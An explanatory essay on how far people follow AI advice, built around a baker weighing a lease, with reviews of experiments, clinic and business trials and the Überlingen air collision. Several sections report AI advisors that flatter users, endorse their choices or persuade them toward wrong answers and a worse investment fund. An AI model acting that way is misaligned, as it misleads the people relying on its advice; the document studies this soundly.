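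Knowledge gives people some protection against bad advice. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage over arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence the advantage was about 17 percentage points, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. The baker should therefore be safer from bad advice about dough than about leases, although even confident participants changed a right answer often enough to be a concern.

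The last experiment also used human advisors, and all participants saw the correct answers. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. On the final question, where the advisor always disagreed with them, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been wrong half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisors with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. So people started out favouring the AI but penalised it much more than human advisors for mistakes, which fits both the 2019 and the 2015 results.

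All of these assistants were set up to persuade. An ordinary chatbot isn't usually instructed to defend its mistakes, so the percentages may be too high for everyday use. Most conversations in the first experiment lasted about a minute, and three of the experiments used only psychology students. The finding about feedback seems more likely to apply to everyday use, since it depends on what people can observe.

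### Liking the advisor and following it

Two experiments, with opposite results on trust, suggest that people's attitudes toward AI do not govern how much they rely on it. Developers and regulators therefore probably could not estimate over-reliance well by asking people how much they trust AI.

Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, and his colleagues asked more than 1,250 people whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI. Most preferred a person. The participants then made investment decisions with real money at stake, and could change them after receiving advice from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor. They shifted their choices as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's, according to *Dislike of Artificial Intelligence Does Not Reduce Its Influence on People*, a report on the study by the Ukrainian news outlet Racurs. The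 researchers compare this to how someone may enjoy videos more but remember more from a text. Young people dislike AI more than older people do and use it more, according to the same report.

Because the researchers assigned the advisors at random, the similar effects can't be explained by people who like AI choosing an AI advisor. In earlier work on the same question, presented as a conference poster (Musso and Kappes, 2023), participants received advice over 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in another, so they had time to get used to their advisor. A baker who says she would never trust a chatbot with her money may still change her own estimate after seeing its figure of 80%.

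In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Participants discussed the choice with a ChatGPT model or another participant, or decided alone. People rated the AI as considerably more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

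This is only weak evidence that the AI had no effect. The reported statistics imply that AI advice could have lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by about £1. Increases and decreases can also cancel out in an average, and a few participants did change their donations by more than £50.

The advice itself is a better explanation, because an advisor that mostly agrees gives people little reason to change their decisions. The AI, which had no instructions to argue for a particular sum, endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the AI did suggest an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisors' £35.90. Yet when the researchers gave the model the decision directly, outside any conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The baker's advisor may therefore recommend something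 different after a ten-minute conversation with her than it would in a test without one.

The comparison that produced the 87% and 47% figures also has a better human baseline than an earlier one. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured flattery, much of their human baseline came from Reddit, where people like to argue. In this study the human advisors chatted live with the people they advised, and the AI was still much more agreeable. Only 64% of participants with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, but the donation result was the same among those who did.

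An advisor that promotes a particular choice can influence people much more. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every case. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. Human advisors who were paid to persuade had a smaller effect. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Trust seems a poor explanation for this, because the disclosure gave people a good reason to be suspicious.

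### Too much deference and too little

People are most likely to over-rely on an advisor when they know little about the question and won't soon learn the answer, and when the advisor argues fluently for one option. All of this applies to the baker's lease. She is like the participants who never saw the correct answers, because she won't know how the shop has done for two years. By then she will have forgotten much of what the advisor told her, and if the shop fails, the failure could have many causes.

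People tend to under-rely on advice when they feel expert or have just seen the advisor make a mistake. If an AI gets the name of the baker's street wrong, she may ignore its advice on the service charge, even though the first error is little evidence of a second. People also avoid AI when they have to choose between it and a human, even if its advice would have influenced them once they heard it. Outside the laboratory, the largest effect of distrust may be that people never ask for advice. Weight of advice can't measure this effect, because it is calculated only for people who receive advice, as everyone assigned to an advisor does in laboratory experiments.

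A field experiment gives some support to the idea that attitudes can matter more when people are free to leave a bank's message unread. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), researchers sent customers of a large European savings bank investment advice from either AI alone or AI and a human banker together. The banker's involvement made the advice more appealing, largely because customers liked the idea of a person taking part.

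Overriding an advisor doesn't necessarily improve the decision either. Moss, Wegner and Zechman studied 3,141 conversations between American investors and an AI investment adviser in early 2024. As Swedroe reports in *AI Meets DIY*, the investors bought only about 10% of the portfolios it recommended, and those they bought later earned less for their risk than those they passed over. Performance also got worse the more investors wrote to the AI, partly because they steered it towards shares that had recently gone up. They were more likely to buy when the AI's tone was optimistic.

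That evidence also has limits. Investors who write long messages may want more risk, the researchers followed the portfolios for only two quarters, and risk-adjusted returns don't account for what the money was for. But it does show people rejecting advice about their own savings that they would have done better to take, which few experiments with quiz questions can do.

Quiz questions have known answers, so researchers can tell exactly when a person was wrong to follow the AI. But these experiments show how people behave when they decide alone, in a few minutes, with a few cents at stake. The baker has weeks to decide, 60,000 to lose, and an accountant to ask. The small payments made people somewhat more careful, and larger stakes may make them more careful still, but nobody in these experiments faced a life-changing loss. Finding out whether people act on personal advice weeks after a conversation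 requires longer studies.

Time and money also help the baker only if she uses them to look at something other than the conversation. Rereading a persuasive answer for three weeks gives her no more feedback than the students had. A participant could have checked the colour of a football shirt by watching the film, and the baker can read the lease, but she can't look up whether a shop that hasn't opened will succeed. On that question, her initial estimate of 50% is the only figure in the conversation that didn't come from the advisor, and she won't have even that if she asks before forming her own estimate.

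## Arranging the decision so that wrong advice is caught

If the baker writes down her 50% before she asks for advice, she can at least see when the advice differs from it, but she then has to decide whether to overrule it. Rejecting advice whenever she doubts it could leave her worse off than accepting all of it, because she would reject good advice along with the bad.

### When overriding the advisor helps

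Suppose she asks about 100 choices between two options, such as whether a supplier's price is fair or too high, and the advisor is right 75% of the time. If she always follows it, she gets 75 right. Each time she overrides wrong advice she gains a right answer, because only one other option is left. Each time she overrides right advice she loses one. If she overrides a share *w* of the wrong advice and a share *r* of the right advice, the number she gets right is

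75 + 25 × *w* − 75 × *r*.

This is above 75 only if she overrides wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which she overrides right advice (*w* > 3*r*).

The 359 people in the chatbot experiment fell just short of this. They followed 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, so they overrode wrong answers about 2.8 times as often as right ones (20.2% against 7.3%). With an advisor that is right 75% of the time, someone with these rates would get about 74.6% right, slightly worse than if she had followed it blindly.

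The ratio she needs is the advisor's accuracy divided by its error rate, which is 1.5 for an advisor that is right 60% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. If her own ratio is between 1.5 and 9, she would improve on the first advisor's results but worsen the second's.

With more than two options, rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee a right choice. Suppose the advisor picks the best of four sites 75% of the time. If the baker rejects a bad pick and chooses at random among the other three, she finds the best site one time in three. To break even, she would need to be nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice.

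The ratio she needs also depends on the stakes, and being quick to doubt makes more sense when the advice is to risk a lot of money. Suppose 75% of the shops the advisor recommends would succeed. Overriding the recommendation saves her 60,000 if the shop would have failed and costs her 40,000 if it would have succeeded, so the ratio she needs falls from 3 to 3 × 40,000 ÷ 60,000 = 2. Someone with the follow rates from the chatbot experiment would gain 15,840 on average per recommendation, compared with 15,000 for someone who always opened the recommended shop.

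### Why people with AI often do worse than AI alone

Researchers can test whether people meet this standard by comparing the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

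Results vary widely around the average. In one set of experiments, the AI was equally accurate on two tasks and participants used the same interface, but the results went in opposite directions.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The same pattern appeared across the whole collection. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The hotel reviews fit this explanation. To improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time, participants had to be more than about 2.7 times as likely to override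 a wrong answer as a right one, and people who are right only 55% of the time have little basis for telling which answers are wrong.

The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance by 0.27 when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options. It raised performance by 0.19 when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. The baker may therefore get more from an advisor by drafting a business plan with it than by asking it to confirm a yes-or-no decision.

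Few of these experiments used chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This loss may not be larger than the 0.23 found two years before, because the margins of error overlap. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so individual figures may contain mistakes. The same pattern appeared in two almost entirely different sets of studies, which is more convincing than either number.

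Researchers identify whether the person or the AI is better by marking their answers afterwards. The baker can't do that for a shop that hasn't opened, so she can't simply leave the decision to the better one. In most of the older experiments, the person and the AI also each made the whole decision, and the person chose between the two answers. The 2024 collection included only three experiments in which each side had its own part of the task, too few for a clear result. By 2026 there were more, and dividing the work was associated with better results by both standards. Those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, so the approach is promising but unproven. The baker's advisor could forecast the loan payments while she judges whether her manager can run the first shop without her.

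### Remedies that mostly make people follow more

A change to an advisor can improve decisions either by helping people tell right advice from wrong or by making them more likely to follow an advisor that is usually right. If a study reports only the share of right decisions, readers can't tell which of these happened.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice in an experiment with 240 people. Each participant judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. Half of the participants received written explanations.

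| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The last column, which the researchers call "appropriate reliance", rose by about five percentage points from the first row to the last. But participants had hardly become better at spotting mistakes, since they followed right advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Their decisions improved because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. In every group, participants would have done better by following all the advice, which would have given them 75%. If the advisor had been right only 40% of the time, the same change in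 behaviour would have made their decisions worse.

Showing participants the model's separate verdicts affected their decisions when the verdicts agreed, but not when they conflicted. On cars where they agreed, showing them cut the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. But agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share a mistake. In ordinary use, conflict can go with a higher error rate, so it may be a useful warning, but participants would have needed to know about that link.

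Other studies of explanations have had similar results. In the 2024 collection, neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence clearly changed how well people and AI did together. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments with chatbots and found that explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but this need not conflict with the other results, since people also gain when they follow a good AI more often.

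An AI advisor that sometimes declines to answer can also change how often people follow the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. Half of the participants received AI advice on every decision. The other half saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, and knew beforehand that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

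Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, the share who switched rose from 38.2% to 53.3% when the AI had sometimes declined to answer. Among the others, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated skilled group also found the task less tiring when they had less advice to weigh against their own opinion. All the advice in the experiment was right, and the researchers randomly chose which questions the AI declined, so the results don't show whether declining helps anyone catch an error.

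Declining could help more if the advisor declined the questions it was likely to get wrong. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of the baker's questions and 60% of the time on the other half, and it answers only the first half. If she gets 70% of the remaining questions right by herself, she is right on 80% overall, compared with 75% if she had followed its advice on everything. If she gets only 55% of them right, she is right on 72.5% overall, which is worse than following all of its advice.

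### Remedies that help people find the mistake

To tell right advice from wrong, a person needs information about the particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. The baker can check a claim about extractor ducts in two minutes if the answer links to the council's licensing page, but not if it only explains why bakeries need ducts.

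General warnings are much less useful. The reviewers cite an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnoses. Such a notice gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. The baker can write her own description. If her advisor got the timetable wrong whenever two jobs could run at the same time, she should check such jobs first.

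Tools for checking help only if people use them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

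People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the button may not explain the whole effect. The experiment also used only false answers, so people who distrusted everything would have appeared to show good judgement. But unlike a warning, a check gives a result that depends on whether the answer is true.

Stated uncertainty works in the same way if the odds are well calibrated. Suppose the advisor is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 60% on the rest, and identifies which are which. Someone who follows advice at the rates seen in the chatbot experiment overrides wrong advice 2.8 times as often as right advice. Overriding therefore improves her results on the 60% answers, where the ratio must exceed 1.5, but not on the 90% answers, where it must exceed 9. If she accepts every 90% answer and uses her judgement on the others, she gets about 77% right overall. If the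 advisor labels every answer "90%", she accepts them all and gets 75% right. Such poor calibration may be one reason showing confidence made no clear difference on average in the 2024 collection.

Deciding before seeing the advice is the easiest remedy, but it has to lead people to check the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite research on "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can accept advice. It reduced over-reliance but took more effort. However, many of the participants who abandoned right answers when a persuasive chatbot disagreed had written those answers down only minutes before, so a first answer offers limited protection.

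Answering a question before seeing the advisor's answer is useful mainly because disagreements show which questions to check. Suppose a baker is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, the advisor is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 60% of the questions, and when they agree they will be right 87.5% of the time. On the other 40%, the advisor will be right 56% of the time, so she should still follow it if she has no further information. But if she checks only those questions, and her checks give the right answer nine times in ten, her overall accuracy will be 88.5%, compared with 75% if she always follows the advisor.

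### When people should obey the machine

All of these remedies take time, and some decisions must be made too quickly to use them. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them will come too close. At cruising height, it warns the pilots about 48 seconds before the closest approach, and about 35 seconds before it, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

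On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the last minute. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the two advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

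The Tupolev's crew had followed a controller who had less information than TCAS. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), the controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own screens and telephoned Zurich eleven times without getting through. TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground, so the controller repeated the order to descend without knowing that it contradicted a TCAS advisory. The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was coming from their left.

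The crew's choice was also consistent with their instructions. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's orders priority over TCAS, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory, as their operator had trained them to do, and the two aircraft collided fatally. A similar collision had nearly happened in Japan 17 months earlier, when a controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other aircraft was descending on the advice of its own system. The pilots saw each other in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people.

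MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, changed its rules in November 2003 so that an advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Several features of the situation justify telling crews to obey:

- TCAS gets its information directly from the other aircraft and works independently of equipment on the ground, so a controller's mistake doesn't mislead it.
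- An advisory appears only when the normal separation of aircraft has failed or is about to. The conflict itself is evidence against the controller's plan.
- The crew has about half a minute, which is too short to find out who is right.
- The advisories work as a pair. A crew that does the opposite of its own advisory makes the other crew's advisory dangerous.
- The task is narrow. TCAS recommends only vertical movements, recalculates every second, and can strengthen or reverse its advice.
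- Obeying an unnecessary advisory usually costs a few hundred feet of height, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everybody on board.

The override inequality leads to the same conclusion. If advisories were right 99% of the time (an invented figure), crews would do better than always obeying only if they were more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong advisory as a right one. They would have to tell the two apart within seconds, often with worse information than the system's.

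The baker's lease decision has almost none of these features. She has weeks to decide, and her advisor has little information about the site beyond what she told it. But a few of her decisions are more like the pilots'. If her payment software warns that a supplier's bank details have changed, she should phone the supplier every time before paying, even when the new details look fine, because the call takes five minutes and a convincing fraud will look fine too.

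### A procedure for the baker

For the lease, she can arrange the work so that a mistake has several chances to show up before she signs.

1. She writes down her own estimate, her break-even point of 60% and her main reason before she opens the chat. She doesn't tell the advisor her estimate, so that it can't simply agree with it.
2. She asks for the options before a verdict, with the likely result of each and a source for every fact that matters. She checks the facts that would change her decision, and only then asks for a recommendation and its odds.
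3. She gets a fresh second opinion. She gives the same facts to another company's model without mentioning the first answer, and asks a solicitor about the lease.
4. If she decides against the advice, she writes down why, in one sentence that names something she could show to somebody else.

A second opinion is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first advisor's. If two advisors are each right 75% of the time on two-option questions and their errors are independent, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. If they are both wrong on 15% of the questions because they learned from similar text, they are right only 81% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 75% of the time. Asking the same model twice is therefore a poor way to get a second opinion, and the solicitor is useful partly because they make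 different mistakes from the model.

Some evidence suggests that asking another AI helps. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Those who consulted another AI answered more accurately, while searching the web made no clear difference. Participants chose their own sources, so the better results may reflect differences between the people rather than help from the second AI. Many people accepted wrong answers they could have checked. Whether they checked depended more on their attitudes, such as how far they already trusted chatbots, than on the answer, and some people checked every answer while others checked none. A fixed procedure helps because the baker then makes the second check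 even when the first answer sounds convincing.

A planner can use her written reason for overriding the advice to check whether the override is likely to help. Suppose 75% of the shops her advisor recommends would succeed, and the previous tenant of one site tells her that he lost half his customers every winter. If she would hear something like this about 30% of the sites that fail and 10% of those that succeed, then among 100 recommended sites she would hear it about 7.5 of the 25 bad ones and 7.5 of the 75 good ones. The chance of success drops to 50%, below her break-even point, and she is right to refuse the lease. If her reason is that she slept badly the night before signing, the chance probably stays at about 75%, because people are likely to sleep badly about as often before signing leases that turn out well as before signing those that don't.

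## Measuring whether the advice improved results

The baker may credit the advisor if her second shop does well and blame it if the shop fails. She could be wrong in either case, because the shop might have done just as well or as badly without the advice.

Suppose 100 bakers each open a shop with help from an advisor, and 70 of the shops succeed. The advice improved their results only if fewer than 70 would have succeeded without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the advice, so they compare the 100 with similar bakers who had no advisor. Letting bakers choose whether to use one would bias the comparison, since those who ask for advice may also budget more carefully. If a lottery decides who gets the advisor, the two groups will start out alike on average, and a large enough difference in their success rates probably comes from the advice.

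Neither liking advice nor following it shows that the advice helped, though both are much easier to ask about. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, counsellors and other people with experience of giving advice to compare AI replies with popular Reddit replies to posts about self-discipline. The raters ranked the AI replies higher, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But nobody tried the advice, so the raters could only guess at its long-term benefit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

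### Three weeks after one conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and the researchers followed up with them afterwards. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, people discussed a problem from their chosen topic. These conditions covered every combination of three features, each present or absent: instructions that stressed safety, instructions to give concrete steps, and access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest.

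About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, whose chats had also produced suggestions. Access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two features made no clear difference. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

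The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up the gap had disappeared, so the personal advice had produced no lasting gain over the hobby conversation.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about a hobby, and their advantage was, if anything, larger. People who act on a suggestion may already be more motivated to change their lives, and would perhaps have felt better anyway. Without a control group, the trial could easily have looked like a success.

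The control group also limits what the trial can show. Its members talked to a friendly chatbot that gave them advice about hobbies, so the trial didn't compare the advice with no conversation at all, or with a talk with a friend. Well-being is also a broad measure. Someone who gets a pay rise by following good advice is better off, even if she is no happier three weeks later.

Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Each participant had only one conversation, with a model from May 2024 that much stronger ones have since replaced. A separate filter blocked potentially harmful replies to 22 participants, so the trial did not test the safety of an unfiltered chatbot.

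Longer studies need a comparison group too. Every participant in the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues talked to an AI, so the experiment can show how attitudes change with use, but not whether the advice helped.

### What gets lost between the model and the user

Results are easier to score for medical cases with agreed answers than for well-being. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they normally would at home.

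When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Information went missing in both directions. People left out symptoms that the model needed, and when a model did mention the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. An invented calculation shows how quickly such losses add up. Suppose a user supplies the crucial facts 60% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time when it has them and never otherwise, and the user recognises a right answer 60% of the time. The chance of a right final answer is

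0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 34%.

A better model could raise only the middle figure, unless it also asked better questions and gave clearer answers. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either. A high score on an exam or with a simulated customer is therefore weak evidence that an advisor will help the baker. She can reduce the first loss by pasting in the whole lease instead of describing it, and by asking what else the advisor needs to know.

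People may tell a machine things they would hide from a person. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So and two colleagues in which participants rated human advisors as more competent. But fear of being judged can keep people from telling a human about embarrassing mistakes, such as frivolous spending. A baker who hides her credit-card debt from an accountant may get worse advice than if she told a chatbot about it.

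### One business mentor, two opposite effects

Researchers can measure the results of business advice in money. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in which 640 Kenyan business owners received either a mentor based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. The researchers found no clear average effect on revenues and profits.

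The average hid a difference between strong and weak businesses. Owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, while those already doing well may have done more than 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, effects of −10% and +15% would average +2.5%, which is hard to tell from zero when profits vary a lot.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions to carry out. For example, the mentor might suggest a new product, a price cut and more advertising. An owner who knows her customers come for quality would skip the price cut. Another who is short of cash and customers might try it first because it is the easiest, and lose money on every sale.

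The baker's first shop does well, so she looks more like the owners who gained. But she is good at running one shop in a street she knows, and may be much worse at judging suggestions about a second shop. The separate estimates for strong and weak businesses are also less certain than the difference between them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might make fewer bad suggestions for the owner to filter out.

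### Better notes, but similar patients

In clinics, researchers can compare how good a plan looks with what happens to the patient. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert.

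*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the first large study of the tool, compared visits to clinicians with and without it. Penda had assigned the tool at random to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

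A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinicians. Its main outcome was patients' health, measured by how many patients' treatment failed within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool ran on GPT-4o in this trial.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a different design at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker wrote a plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A doctor on site examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

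| Study | Doctors who only read the notes | Patients, tests and doctors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues (39,849 visits) | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | 3.8% of patients felt no better with AI, 4.3% without (could be chance) |
| Agweyu and colleagues (9,347 patients) | Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans all better with AI | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without (could be chance) |
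| Abaluck and colleagues (660 patients) | Plans better after AI comments | Doctors on site saw little or no improvement, and tests found no clear rise in detected illness |

In all three studies, people who read the paperwork saw an improvement, but it was much harder to find one in the patients. This may be partly because a model can make a plan more complete and consistent without knowing anything the health worker failed to notice. A reader who has only the notes can't see what is missing from them. The tool's users are no better at judging whether it helped. In the first Penda study, every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved their care.

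The patient results don't rule out a benefit. The raw failure rate in the second Penda trial was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Only about 2% of treatments failed without AI, so even a perfect tool could have helped only about one patient in 50 by this measure. Some benefits, such as better blood pressure control, would also take longer than 14 days to appear. The AI cost four US cents per patient, so a very small gain might be worth paying for.

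The advice can still help in individual cases. Michigan Public describes a Penda clinician who says she would have sent a sick child home if the tool hadn't prompted her to look again, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. But one case can't show how often the tool helps, or how often it distracts a clinician from something else.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

Results look better when the advisor has one specific mistake to correct. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, asked people how strongly they agreed with ten common financial misconceptions, on a scale from −100 to 100. A GPT-4o chatbot then discussed with each person the misconception they held most strongly, using arguments from finance professors. Agreement fell about 30 points more than it did for a neutral statement the same people discussed in the same way. Much of the change remained ten days later.

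A second experiment, with 721 people, tested whether the chatbot's instructions mattered.

| What participants did | Average change in the belief, compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief grew stronger by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot with instructions to correct them | 49 points weaker | No clear difference from the unrelated task |
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot without such instructions | No clear change | 27.6% |
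| Wrote down their own reasons for the belief | No clear change | About 20% |
| Completed an unrelated task | – | 10.8% |

The chatbot without corrective instructions may have done harm because GPT-4o was inconsistent and sometimes agreed with the misconceptions when the researchers asked about them directly. A baker who believes that a busy street guarantees customers may therefore become more confident in that belief after asking a chatbot for its thoughts. She would do better to ask for the strongest evidence against it.

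The comparison has two weaknesses. Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so the extra time may partly explain its success. The researchers also excluded people who sent it too few relevant messages, which left 144 of the 189 in that group, while the other groups lost hardly anyone. Even if none of the 45 excluded people had changed their minds at all, the average effect would still be about 37 points.

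Ross and colleagues measured people's beliefs but did not track their savings. Someone can accept that she holds too much of her money in one company's shares and still not sell any.

### Why the results differ

The effect of advice depends a lot on who chooses which recommendations to follow. In Nigeria, the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Penda's clinicians often rejected good advice. An expert panel rated 92% of a sample of red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed fewer than 20% of them in full, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases. Laboratory studies of deference also found people accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, but the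 health workers in Nigeria and at Penda were making decisions as part of their jobs.

An organisation can change how people filter advice. In the first month of the earlier Penda study, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who didn't. Managers then coached the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The baker has no manager, so she would have to set herself a rule, such as answering every serious warning in writing before she signs anything.

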